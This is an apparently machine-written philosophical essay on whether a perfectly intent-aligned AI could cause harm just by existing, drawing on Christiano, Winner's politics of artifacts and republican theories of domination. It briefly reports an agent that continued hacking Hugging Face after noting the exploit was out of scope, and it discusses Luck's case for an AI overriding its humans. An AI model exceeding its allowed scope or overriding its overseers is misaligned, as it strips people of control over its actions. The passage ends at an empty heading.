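# Can a perfectly intent-aligned AI still be harmful simply by existing?

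## What intent alignment covers and what it leaves out

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Intent alignment is one of the narrowest of the several goals that researchers call "alignment". An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, where the operator might be a single user, a company or a government. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that lack this property and work against the people who run them. A separate question is whether a perfectly intent-aligned AI could still do harm because of what it is able to do. Ajeya Cotra, in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, thinks intent alignment is too weak to rule this out. She uses "perfect alignment" to mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world.

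### Christiano's definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the standard definition of intent alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. He separates the assistant's motives from their knowledge and ability, and the definition covers only the motives, so an assistant who learns more about H becomes a better assistant but no more aligned.

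In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H would rather have oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because he reads "trying to do what H wants" *de dicto* rather than *de re*. Read *de re*, the phrase refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and A is not trying to get oranges. Read *de dicto*, it refers to A's aim as A would describe it, which is to do whatever H wants, and buying apples is an honest attempt at that. An aligned A would also consider whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters to H and how annoying the question would be, and it could get that wrong too.

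So an aligned AI can still make many kinds of mistakes. It can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or see the side effect and fail to realise that H would mind. It can make moral errors. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A mistake about fruit wastes a trip, but the same kind of honest mistake about a drug dose could kill H. The definition also includes only A and H, so what A does to H's neighbours or competitors affects whether A counts as aligned only as far as H cares about them.

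Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for an AI to try, and the meaning of "what H wants" is even less clear. Others think the definition is too narrow. One alternative is to call an AI misaligned whenever its behaviour turns out to be harmful. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a good reason to resist this. In his example, an AI invents the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in the year 2000, just as its makers would have hoped. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a standard based purely on outcomes would make that AI misaligned decades later, though nothing about it had changed. Such a standard would also settle the present question by definition, because any AI that did harm would count as misaligned.

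From here on, suppose that the AI is perfectly intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. It has no hidden aims and never deceives or disobeys its operator. Actual systems fall short of this. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but then reasoned that they should continue because the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing it. The supposition rules out every case like that one. It still allows honest mistakes, but those should become rarer as an AI becomes more competent. The harder cases are harms that remain when the AI is obedient and competent, some of which plausibly get worse as its competence increases.

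The supposition about motives is an idealisation, but most of the capabilities already exist. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. It also found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Both figures were out of date within months. As of December 2026, AI has more than a billion users, its agents often complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and it has proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

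### Three readings of "simply by existing"

A capability is what an AI is able to do, regardless of what it or its operator chooses to do. Someone who calls an AI harmful "simply by existing" could mean that the harm comes when someone has the capability, when many people can get it, or when the AI's operator uses it as intended. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

A government could have an AI able to read every message its citizens send, and never switch it on. Anyone who thinks the citizens are already worse off is claiming that possession alone can harm them, since the government has not abused the AI and there has been no accident.

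Großmann describes a case that shows the effect of availability. Anyone could always send a public office hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but doing so took time and money, and many institutions rely on that to limit how many they receive. AI can make mass filing easy and cheap enough to overwhelm an office built for human-scale input. No single filing does the damage, and every filer may be sincere. The office might also charge a fee or close its online form before any flood arrives. Ordinary applicants would then be burdened because of something other people *could* do, which is why availability is different from use.

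Predictive policing, in which software directs patrols to the areas where it expects crime, is an example of harm from use. Police observe more crime where more of them patrol, their observations go back into the model, and the model sends still more police. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, who showed that this loop can escalate unchecked even when police observe crime at its true rate wherever they go. This software is much simpler than the AI at issue here, but it does what the police department asked, and the harm starts only when the department uses it.

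The differences matter most for remedies. A court order forbidding the government to run its message reader would address a complaint about use but not one about possession. Restricting who can buy a mass-filing tool does not affect a police department that already has its software. The possession claim is also the most demanding of the three, because it requires identifying a harm before anyone has used the capability.

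### Misuse and harm that nobody intends

The most obvious way for an intent-aligned AI to do damage is misuse, in which an obedient AI helps an operator carry out harm that the operator intends. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that successful alignment is part of what makes this harm possible. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. To set up a totalitarian state with an AGI, an aspiring dictator would need one that is at least sufficiently aligned with him to follow his orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, but they argue that many current techniques plausibly do raise it.

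What intent alignment covers depends largely on who counts as the operator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misuse as a user instructing the AI to cause harm *against the intent of the developer*. On that definition, a model that refuses to help a hacker is doing what it should. But if the hacker is the operator, the same refusal is a failure of intent alignment. An AI perfectly aligned with whoever is using it would never refuse anyone. An AI perfectly aligned with its developer could refuse the hacker, but it would have no independent reason to refuse the developer.

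Harmful intention can also be hard to see from a single exchange. Großmann describes a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but meets a target built on unfamiliar software. Without help, the group might give up. An AI explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is permissible on its own, but together they may make the attack feasible. This is still misuse because the operator intends the harm, even though none of the AI's answers looks like an attack.

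An intent-aligned AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Perfect intent alignment addresses misalignment, at least where developer and operator are the same, but mistakes and structural risks remain. Their example of a mistake is an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues leave these risks out of their technical plan because, they say, such risks often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a reasonable choice for a developer, but it means that one of the more detailed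 technical plans for AI safety leaves out much of the unintended harm an obedient AI might do.

Christiano treats intent alignment as only one part of "making AI go well." In a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*, he placed it beside two others: making systems competent and coping with their impacts. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described the non-alignment risk that scared him most. AI could change how people talk to each other and think about what they want, and society could settle on values it would not otherwise have reached. Nobody would notice the error, because by then people would be content with those values.

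### Causal and constitutive harm

Most of the harms discussed so far are causal, meaning that a capability brings them about through a chain of events. For example, a hacker uses an AI, which makes a hospital's computers fail, and a patient dies. A constitutive harm is a state of affairs itself, such as being in another's power, rather than a later effect of it. The unused message reader could involve either kind. If citizens hear about it and stop criticising the government, the harm is causal, and possession alone was enough to produce it. If they are worse off even though they never find out and nothing ever happens to them, the harm is constitutive.

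Causal claims need some limit on how long the causal chain can be. In the interview with Filan, Christiano asked whether nuclear war counts as a risk of the industrial revolution, and thought it reasonable to count it that way. By the same reasoning, once AI systems do most of the work in the world, a great many future disasters would count as AI disasters. For a causal claim to be informative about AI, it has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the capability.

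A more basic doubt about constitutive claims is whether cases like these involve any such harm at all. Philosophers have debated a related question, whether a "pure risk" is a harm. A pure risk never leads to the bad event, and the person at risk never learns of it. H. Orri Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* gives the example of Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under stress, but who never meets such stress and dies without knowing about the condition. Harm in this debate means a setback to a legitimate interest. Stefánsson is answering Rowe, who denies that pure risk is a harm. In Rowe's example, a lottery machine will fire a gun at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench, if it draws ball 13. Suppose a perfect predictor can tell that ball 13 won't come up. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay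 nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

Stefánsson replies by redefining "risk". He takes the probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible. If a perfect predictor is possible, the probability of ball 13 is zero, and Adam was never at risk. If no such predictor is possible, the risk is a fact about the world, like temperature, and it can set back Adam's interest in safety whether or not he knows about it.

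This seems right, but it only partly helps someone who objects to possession. On Stefánsson's account, the citizens in the example are harmed if and only if the best-informed observer would see some chance that the government will switch the reader on. If that chance is zero, there is no risk to complain of, and anyone who still sees a harm has to locate it in the power itself.

The word "constitute" can also mislead. Wodak (2024), in *Regulating speech*, discusses the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan's view that a sexist remark between colleagues can constitute harm by making it permissible, in that place, to degrade women. On her account, the remark enacts a norm, and harm results when people follow it. Wodak points out that this makes the harm depend on the remark's results, so in the terms used here it is causal. He also doubts that harm is the main thing wrong with the remark. He thinks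 the better objection is that it degrades women, and it isn't obvious that being degraded always leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A similar doubt applies to AI. It might be unjust for one company to hold unrivalled power over everyone else, even if merely holding that power harms no one.

### Where the main views place the harm

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power, so a society that adopts the technology also adopts its politics. Philosophers who write about domination consider it a harm in itself to be subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect obedient AI to shift power away from most people, because institutions that stop depending on human work and consent have less reason to serve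 humans. Defenders of the social construction of technology attribute the harm to society, because they think social groups determine what a technology is for and what it does. Theorists of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or easier for a particular user, argue that a technology can make some harms easier to commit without forcing anyone to commit them.

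## The view that some technologies require a political order

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is an essay about factories, bridges, farm machines and nuclear weapons. These have no aims of their own, so they cannot disobey their operators. If Winner is right that some of them still bring a particular arrangement of power with them, making an AI obedient would not stop it from doing the same.

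Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He was answering the common advice that technology itself doesn't matter, only the social or economic system around it. He thinks this advice is a useful corrective to the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit it. Taken literally, though, it implies that someone who knows which powerful people were behind a machine has nothing left to learn from the machine itself. Winner wanted people to study both the technology and the system around it.

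### Two claims about technology and power

Winner makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that people can settle a political issue by how they design or arrange a device. His best-known example is Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island, which he says kept buses and their poorer passengers off the parkways. Later writers dispute the story.

In another of his examples, Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, but unskilled workers could operate them, so McCormick no longer needed the skilled men who had organised the union. By the time he abandoned the machines after three years, he had destroyed the union.

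A design can also settle an issue without anyone intending it to. Winner mentions the buses, buildings and pavements that kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. By 1980, after disabled people had campaigned for change, designers were altering many of them. Winner thinks people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, because equipment, investment and habit later fix the early choices.

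The stronger claim is that some technologies are inherently political, meaning that they "appear to require, or to be strongly compatible with," a particular kind of political relationship. Winner thinks neither a different design nor a switch from capitalism to socialism would make a significant difference for these technologies, so the important decision is whether to adopt them at all.

The two claims lead to different advice about AI. If AI is political only in the way that McCormick's machines were, people who object to its effects can ask for a different design or owner. If it is inherently political, they would have to refuse AI itself.

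### Required or compatible, inside or outside

Winner draws two distinctions among arguments that technologies are inherently political. The first is whether a technology requires a particular arrangement of power or is only strongly compatible with one. The second is whether that arrangement exists among the people who run the technology or in the wider society. Winner does not work through all four combinations, but his essay contains a possible example of each.

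| | Inside the technical system | In society at large |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Engels on cotton mills and ships; Chandler on railways; the atom bomb | The environmentalist Denis Hayes's suggestion that safe reliance on nuclear power may need a totalitarian state |
| Strongly compatible | Large industrial systems and central management, on a more cautious reading of Chandler's evidence | Solar power and local democracy |

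"Required" here means practical necessity, not logical necessity. A car requires wheels because it won't run without them, although a car with no wheels isn't a contradiction. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, observe that Winner comes close to a claim about what makes a technology possible at all, but that the word "practical" limits his claim to conditions that can be described empirically. This makes the claim easier to check but also conditional, because a practical requirement depends on what people want the technology to do. A railway needs many managers to run safely and on time, but it might need fewer if its owners tolerated delays and occasional crashes.

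Friedrich Engels made the oldest modern version of this argument in *On Authority*, written in 1872 in answer to anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He asks them to imagine that the workers already own the cotton mill. Authority would survive the revolution, he argues, because the cotton would still have to pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everyone would still have to keep the hours that the steam engine requires.

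Engels asks for less obedience than Winner's summary suggests. Winner has him saying that workers must subordinate their wills to the people in charge of the factory, but Engels has the workers agree on the hours among themselves and settle other questions by majority vote where possible. Each worker must then go along with the decision, a requirement that a democratically run mill could meet. Engels insists on obedience to a single person only for a ship at sea in time of danger. Winner adds that a docked ship needs only a caretaker, so even this requirement comes from using the ship and not from owning it.

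The mill needed fixed hours because hundreds of people worked on connected steps. If an obedient AI ran every step, nobody would have to turn up on time, though somebody would still decide what the mill made and who got the proceeds. Winner points out that Karl Marx, Engels's collaborator, expected something similar, arguing in *Capital* that mechanisation would make the old hierarchical division of labour obsolete.

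The business historian Alfred Chandler made a more detailed case in *The Visible Hand* (1977). Moving goods and passengers safely over long distances by rail took a large staff of managers to coordinate the trains and maintain the track, and the small family firms that had dominated business could not do it. Winner finds this case impressive but does not call central management a requirement. Defenders of worker self-management could point to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Chandler's evidence shows that central management worked and family firms did not, but not whether another arrangement would have worked as well.

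Advocates of solar power said that it makes good technical sense to spread solar equipment over many small sites, and that local people can understand and control it more easily than a huge power station. This is a weaker claim than saying that solar power requires democracy. Winner doubts even the weaker claim, because he thinks the social results would depend on the particular hardware and institutions people chose.

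Winner's discussion of plutonium is more useful for thinking about AI, because it shows how something optional can come to look necessary. In the 1970s, some people proposed dealing with a shortage of uranium by fueling reactors with plutonium, which terrorists might steal. Winner cites a 1975 article by Russell Ayres, who expected a growing stock of plutonium to create pressure for a powerful central authority to guard it. The measures could include background checks, wiretaps and informers. Ayres thought that after a theft, the case for "turning the country upside down" to find the plutonium would be overwhelming.

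None of this is strictly required, since a government could accept some risk of theft and leave its citizens alone. But Winner expects that once the reactors are running, few people will take that option seriously, and those who do will be dismissed as "dreamers and fools". An AI that could help someone build a weapon would give a government a similar reason to watch everyone who had a copy, even if every copy faithfully obeyed its operator.

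### Why the atom bomb is the strongest case

Winner calls the atom bomb "an inherently political artifact" without the caution he shows about railways. He argues that "as long as it exists at all," it is so lethal that it has to be controlled by a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to any influence that could make the bomb's workings unpredictable.

Winner's argument about the bomb is stronger than the one about ships because it applies to any state that has the bomb, even if it never uses it. A bomb in storage still needs guards and officers who follow orders, whereas a ship in dock can do without its captain. A democracy with the bomb needs a strict chain of command as much as a dictatorship does, and Winner says that democracies must then try to stop the habits of that command from spreading into the rest of political life.

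The alternatives to central control are also much worse for nuclear weapons than for a railway. Many sensible people would be willing to try a worker-managed railway. Central control of nuclear weapons is still only a practical necessity, since a state could leave its bombs unguarded. But one person acting alone could then destroy a city, and no government that wanted to survive would take that chance.

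Even so, the argument doesn't yet show that the bomb harms anyone by existing. It shows that the people who handle the bomb must work in a hierarchy, and armies were hierarchies long before 1945. That hierarchy might spread, which would be a causal harm. Winner offers a little evidence that this can happen with industrial organisations. He cites a study of American business leaders who were impatient with "one man, one vote" and treated the firm's authority structure as a model for the rest of society, but he calls such findings "far from conclusive". It might also be bad in itself for a few people to hold that much power over everyone else. This would be a constitutive harm, but Winner doesn't argue for it in his essay.

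The public uses AI every day without a chain of command, so AI in general is not like the atomic bomb. The comparison works only for capabilities where a single unauthorised use could be catastrophic and nobody has a good defence. There may be some of these, and companies already restrict access to some of their strongest models, but the comparison has to be justified separately for each capability.

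For capabilities like that, perfect obedience makes an AI more like the bomb. A bomb needs a chain of command partly because it works equally well for whoever controls it, and an AI perfectly aligned with whoever is using it would do the same. An AI that refused some orders might need less guarding, but it would not be perfectly aligned with its user.

### The tomato harvester

Engineers built the bomb to destroy things, so it isn't surprising that people have to guard it. The mechanical tomato harvester, another of Winner's examples, is closer to what most people hope for from AI, since its makers only wanted to get a tedious job done more cheaply. The plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen started work on it at the University of California, Davis in 1949. Their colleagues laughed at the project for about a decade, during which the prototypes mostly crushed the tomatoes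 (de la Peña, 2013). Eventually Hanna found a thick-skinned, oval tomato that could survive the machine.

The harvester cuts whole plants from the ground and shakes off the fruit. It saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. In 1963, about 60 machines picked around 1% of California's industrial tomato crop. By 1968, more than 1,450 machines picked 95%.

Each mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000, so it paid for itself only on a large acreage. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage of tomatoes rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester did what its makers built it to do, and nobody had plotted to concentrate the industry. Winner notes that William Friedland and Amy Barton, whose research he draws on, specifically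 cleared the inventors of that motive.

It is less clear how much of this the machine caused. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, gives similar job figures, with 44,000 harvest workers in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983. But he points out that over 85% of the 1963 workers were braceros, Mexican men whom the United States admitted for seasonal farm work under a programme that ended in 1964. Most of them would have lost those jobs anyway. Martin also reports that the number of tomato farms fell by 63% between 1945 and 1964, mostly before the machine arrived, and by only 36% between 1959 and 1978.

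That last figure is hard to reconcile with Winner's, which imply a fall of 85% in about a decade. The figures may cover different kinds of farm. Martin worked at Davis while lawyers for a group of farmworkers were suing the university over its mechanisation research, so he was not neutral. His point about the braceros is still a good one, and part of it is supported by a much stronger critic of the harvester, Carlisle-Cummins, in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (2015). She describes an industry that rushed to adopt the machine because it expected to lose 80% of its cheap labour. In one version of the story she gives, tomato growing would almost certainly have moved to Mexico otherwise.

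If so, many of the farms and jobs would have disappeared even without the harvester. The harvester probably helped decide which growers survived. De la Peña reports that most of the farmers who grew tomatoes in 1960 were out of the business by 1967. Ernst Blackwelder, who manufactured the machines, said that farmers who could not "grow for the machine" dropped out.

Winner discusses the harvesters among the flexible technologies, for which one can easily imagine a similar device with very different consequences, and he notes that adding electronic sorters later changed the harvester's effect on wealth and power. But he also writes that the harvesters are "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing", which sounds like a claim about inherent politics. The flexible reading is better, because although each machine was expensive enough that it had to cover a lot of land,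 one grower didn't have to farm all of that land. Small growers could in principle have shared a machine through a cooperative.

The history of other crops also counts against the view that some technologies require a political order. In *Replacing humans with machines*, Baur and Iles compare attempts to mechanise the growing and harvesting of tomatoes, nuts, peaches and lettuce in California between 1945 and 1980. The outcomes varied widely, depending on crop biology, supply chains, finance, and beliefs about labour, race and immigration.

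The harvester supports Winner's claim that a design can settle a political issue even when nobody intends it to, but it doesn't show that a technology can be political by nature. It also isn't a case of harm from possession, since harvesters put people out of work only when they were used.

Whether the harvester was harmful overall is a separate question. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, in the magazine Choices, cites a 1970 estimate by the economists Schmitz and Seckler that the gains to society far exceeded the possible losses to workers and small farms. But nobody compensated the people who lost out or, in most cases, even identified them. The university denied the farmworkers' charges and argued that accepting them "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application." The plaintiffs won at first but lost on appeal, after ten years of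 litigation.

The university had a point, because almost every useful invention leaves someone worse off, and if that were enough to make a technology harmful, nearly all of them would be. The farmworkers had a stronger complaint about who chose the research and who bore its effects. An obedient AI that cut costs in the same way would be open to the same complaint despite its obedience.

### What AI in government requires and attracts

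Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, apply Winner's theory to governments' use of AI. They think writers have paid too little attention to his idea of inherently political artifacts, meaning ones that practically require or strongly attract certain social and political conditions. In their view, AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires a new, horizontally oriented governance structure and attracts partnerships between governments and private companies. They argue that governments must recognise that AI is inherently political in this way if they are to resist the private sector's growing power.

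AI needs data, expertise and infrastructure, but a government can get these in more than one way. If "horizontal" means that separate public bodies work together as partners, the appeal is clear, because one agency may hold the records while another has the engineers. The Dutch government is doing something like this, with a team that is developing a joint approach to AI for all levels of government (NL Digital Government, 2026). But the Dutch government chose this structure. A more centralised state could instead order its agencies to hand their data to a single ministry, and the AI would still run, though this might be a worse way to govern.

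AI has so many uses that it is even less likely to require a single structure. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026) sorts government uses of AI into 13 categories across policymaking, public services and internal management. A tool that summarises letters for one office hardly needs the same organisation as a system that combines tax, housing and health records.

"Attracts" is the right word for partnerships with companies, because AI is strongly compatible with them. Companies have much of the expertise and many of the computers, so buying from them is usually easiest, but a government with enough money could hire its own engineers and run models on its own machines. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* lists dependence on private vendors as one of the main challenges, because it leaves governments with less information and power than their suppliers. This is a reason to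 worry about the partnerships, but it isn't evidence that AI cannot work without them. Overall, Keymolen and van der Haak argue plausibly for compatibility but only weakly for requirement.

Other recent work on Winner also suggests that AI is flexible. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, Williams (2026) argues that neither AI nor the forms it now tends to take are inevitable. One of his examples is the training of language models on more than 600,000 emails from Enron, a company that collapsed after a fraud. Developers liked the collection because it was free or cheap, but it also contains slurs and messages in which employees rated pictures of women. A developer who chose it to save money could unintentionally build those prejudices into a model, but could also have chosen other data. This is the same kind of politics as the tomato harvester's. Longo and Coeckelbergh add that social media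 algorithms, unlike bridges, recalibrate constantly. That makes it harder to find the fixed, intractable properties on which a claim of inherent politics depends.

A flexible technology can still become hard to change. In a later essay that Longo and Coeckelbergh discuss, Winner wrote that telephones, cars and computers soon become so much a part of ordinary activity that "life would scarcely be thinkable without them". A government agency could become this dependent on a supplier's AI within a few years, as it moved its records onto the system and lost the staff who knew how to work without it. Its officials might then sincerely say that they had no alternative to the partnership, although they had several when they signed the first contract.

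## The view that unchecked power is itself a harm

Winner left open whether it is bad in itself for a few people to hold great power over everyone else. Philosophers known as republicans think it is. They take their name from the Roman republic, where a free person, unlike a slave, had no master (*dominus*). On their view, a person can lose freedom to someone who never does anything to them. If they are right, an AI could make people unfree before anyone used it.

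### Pettit's three conditions

Philip Pettit, who has done the most to develop this view, gave three conditions for domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts force as interference, along with attaching a penalty to an option and deceiving or manipulating someone about it. Interference is "arbitrary" when it is up to the agent who does it and the person subject to it has no control over it, so it need not be cruel or unreasonable. Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled".

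Simpson (2017) shows why control matters with an example in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If the friend then holds on to the key as agreed, this is interference but not domination, because it is on the drinker's own terms. It would be domination if the friend kept the key out of spite, or even out of concern for the drinker's health.

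Republican theorists rely most on the case of a kind master who lets his slave do whatever he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the slave is free for as long as this lasts. Pettit thinks the slave is not free at all, because he does what he likes only with his master's permission. Pettit's modern examples include a husband whose society gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can fire workers at will. Either might be kind, and might even wish not to have the power.

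### Why a power that nobody uses still removes freedom

Pettit's argument in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) starts from an objection by the liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If people are free whenever nothing stops them from doing what they want, a view Pettit finds in Thomas Hobbes, then a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper either. If a doorkeeper can shut any door at will, people can go through only with his permission, and he has "standby" control over them.

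Pettit also argues, in a passage that Simpson quotes, that nobody can become free by "cozying up to the powerful". The reasoning is the same as in the prisoner's case. A slave who flatters his master into leaving him alone still seems to be a slave, though he lives better than before. If freedom were only a matter of being left alone, he would be free.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the *probability* of interference explains everything that matters here. A kind master may not stay kind, and his slave has to keep flattering him. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone, foraging and meditating. His neighbours are in his power, but Kramer thinks he takes none of their freedom away.

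Pettit answers that people under someone's power have reason to be concerned about the chance of interference and, separately, about being in that person's power at all. Making interference less likely reduces only the first concern. There could therefore be something wrong with the unused message reader even if the government were certain never to switch it on, because the citizens have lost the freedom to write to each other without the government's permission.

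On this account, being subject to this power is itself the harm, even if the citizens don't know about it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over them was still unfree at the time. Pettit thinks the dominator does have to know, because an agent unaware of its means of interfering doesn't yet have the power to interfere. This matters for AI because an operator may not know everything a new system can do. A government that bought the message reader as a translation tool would begin to dominate its citizens only when someone there worked out what else it could do.

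Pettit is mainly concerned with domination that affects basic liberties, such as speech, association and choice of work, so he doesn't treat every case of domination as a serious complaint. His rule of thumb is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He thinks people can pass it despite large differences in wealth.

Others accept that something is wrong between the kind master and his slave, but deny that it is the master's power. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit discusses, thinks the deeper problem is that the slave ranks as the master's inferior. Pettit tests this on Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were Nora's problem, her husband Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting the power the law gives him. Pettit thinks she needs the law to change, which seems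 right. The choice between the two views matters for AI because Kolodny thinks people can be inferior only to other individual people. On his view, a company or a machine could never subordinate anyone, although the people running it could.

### Sparrow's case against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Since then, many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, have tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of pets with a kind owner. It could interfere in their lives whenever it chose, so by Pettit's conditions it would be their master however well it treated them.

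Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest and resist its decisions, even when those decisions are good. A friendly AI that interfered only when this was in our interests would not meet that condition by doing so, since a benevolent dictator might do the same.

An AI that asked us what we wanted and carried it out, as a civil service carries out laws, could still hold unchecked power. Sparrow sees some merit in this arrangement, and he accepts that people can use AI as a tool for their own ends, but he thinks power must be "hostage to reason" in two ways. A government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and it has to lose its power if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but the literature on superintelligence assumes that a superintelligence would outwit anyone who tried to overthrow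 it. It would therefore consult people only for as long as it chose to.

Sparrow thinks we would be unfree even if the AI would *never* want to act against us, because it could harm us if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. We would be free only if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He suspects that such a system might not be a genuine agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests. He concludes that if research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all.

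His least convincing answer concerns an AI that would never want to harm us, which is the case that matters most for perfect alignment. A kind master could hurt his slave if he wanted to, and this is frightening partly because he might start to want to. If the AI's motives cannot change, it is less clear what people would be at the mercy of. According to Simpson, Pettit himself accepts a check inside the powerful agent's own mind if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A doorkeeper with a paralysing fear of shutting doors, for example, controls nobody. So whether a perfectly aligned superintelligence would dominate people depends on whether its alignment makes it unable to harm them, as a phobia would, or only unwilling, as kindness does.

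### Luck's parallel with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in numbered steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want there to be no friendly super-AI.
4. Therefore, we should want there to be no friendly super-AI.

He supports the third step with two further premises. The first is that if we want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices. The second is that a friendly super-AI could interfere in this way.

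Luck then puts God in place of the super-AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons, might consult us first, and would never want to do wrong. But nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. If Sparrow's answers work against a friendly AI, they work against God too, and anyone who accepts them should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people who would like God to exist can avoid this conclusion by denying that the answers work against a friendly AI.

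To show why they should, Luck describes two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack alien civilisations before they can become a threat. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the future with the dominating AI is plainly better. He concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom rather than the most freedom possible, meaning as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for an agent that interferes only when this is right.

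The parallel holds up to a point, because God would have everything that makes Sparrow's AI a master, and more of it. But a person could accept the conclusion and be glad that there is no God. The two also differ in how far they can be trusted, because on Swinburne's account God's goodness follows from God's nature, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on engineers having got it right. Finally, nobody decides whether God exists, but the people who built a superintelligence would be choosing a master for everyone else, probably without asking most of them. That gives everyone else a complaint they could not have about God.

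The example of the aliens also does little to defend an intent-aligned AI, because the AI has to override the humans it works for to stop the attack. If those humans were its operator, a perfectly intent-aligned AI would help them plan the attack. Luck's defence covers an AI that has good values and can act on them against our wishes, but not an obedient one.

Luck finds some support in parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because without this power children would lose the care and intimacy they need. She favors raising children in whatever way involves the least domination. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he concludes only that domination is sometimes permissible.

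The comparison with parents supports little more than that. Children need somebody's care, but humanity has so far managed without a superintelligence. Parents also lose their power as their children grow up, and a court can remove a child from an abusive parent. Sparrow's superintelligence would keep its power indefinitely, and no court would have authority over it.

Luck and Sparrow agree that people would be less free under a friendly super-AI, but disagree about whether that loss could be worth it. Luck himself isn't particularly confident that a super-AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

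### Who dominates when the AI obeys

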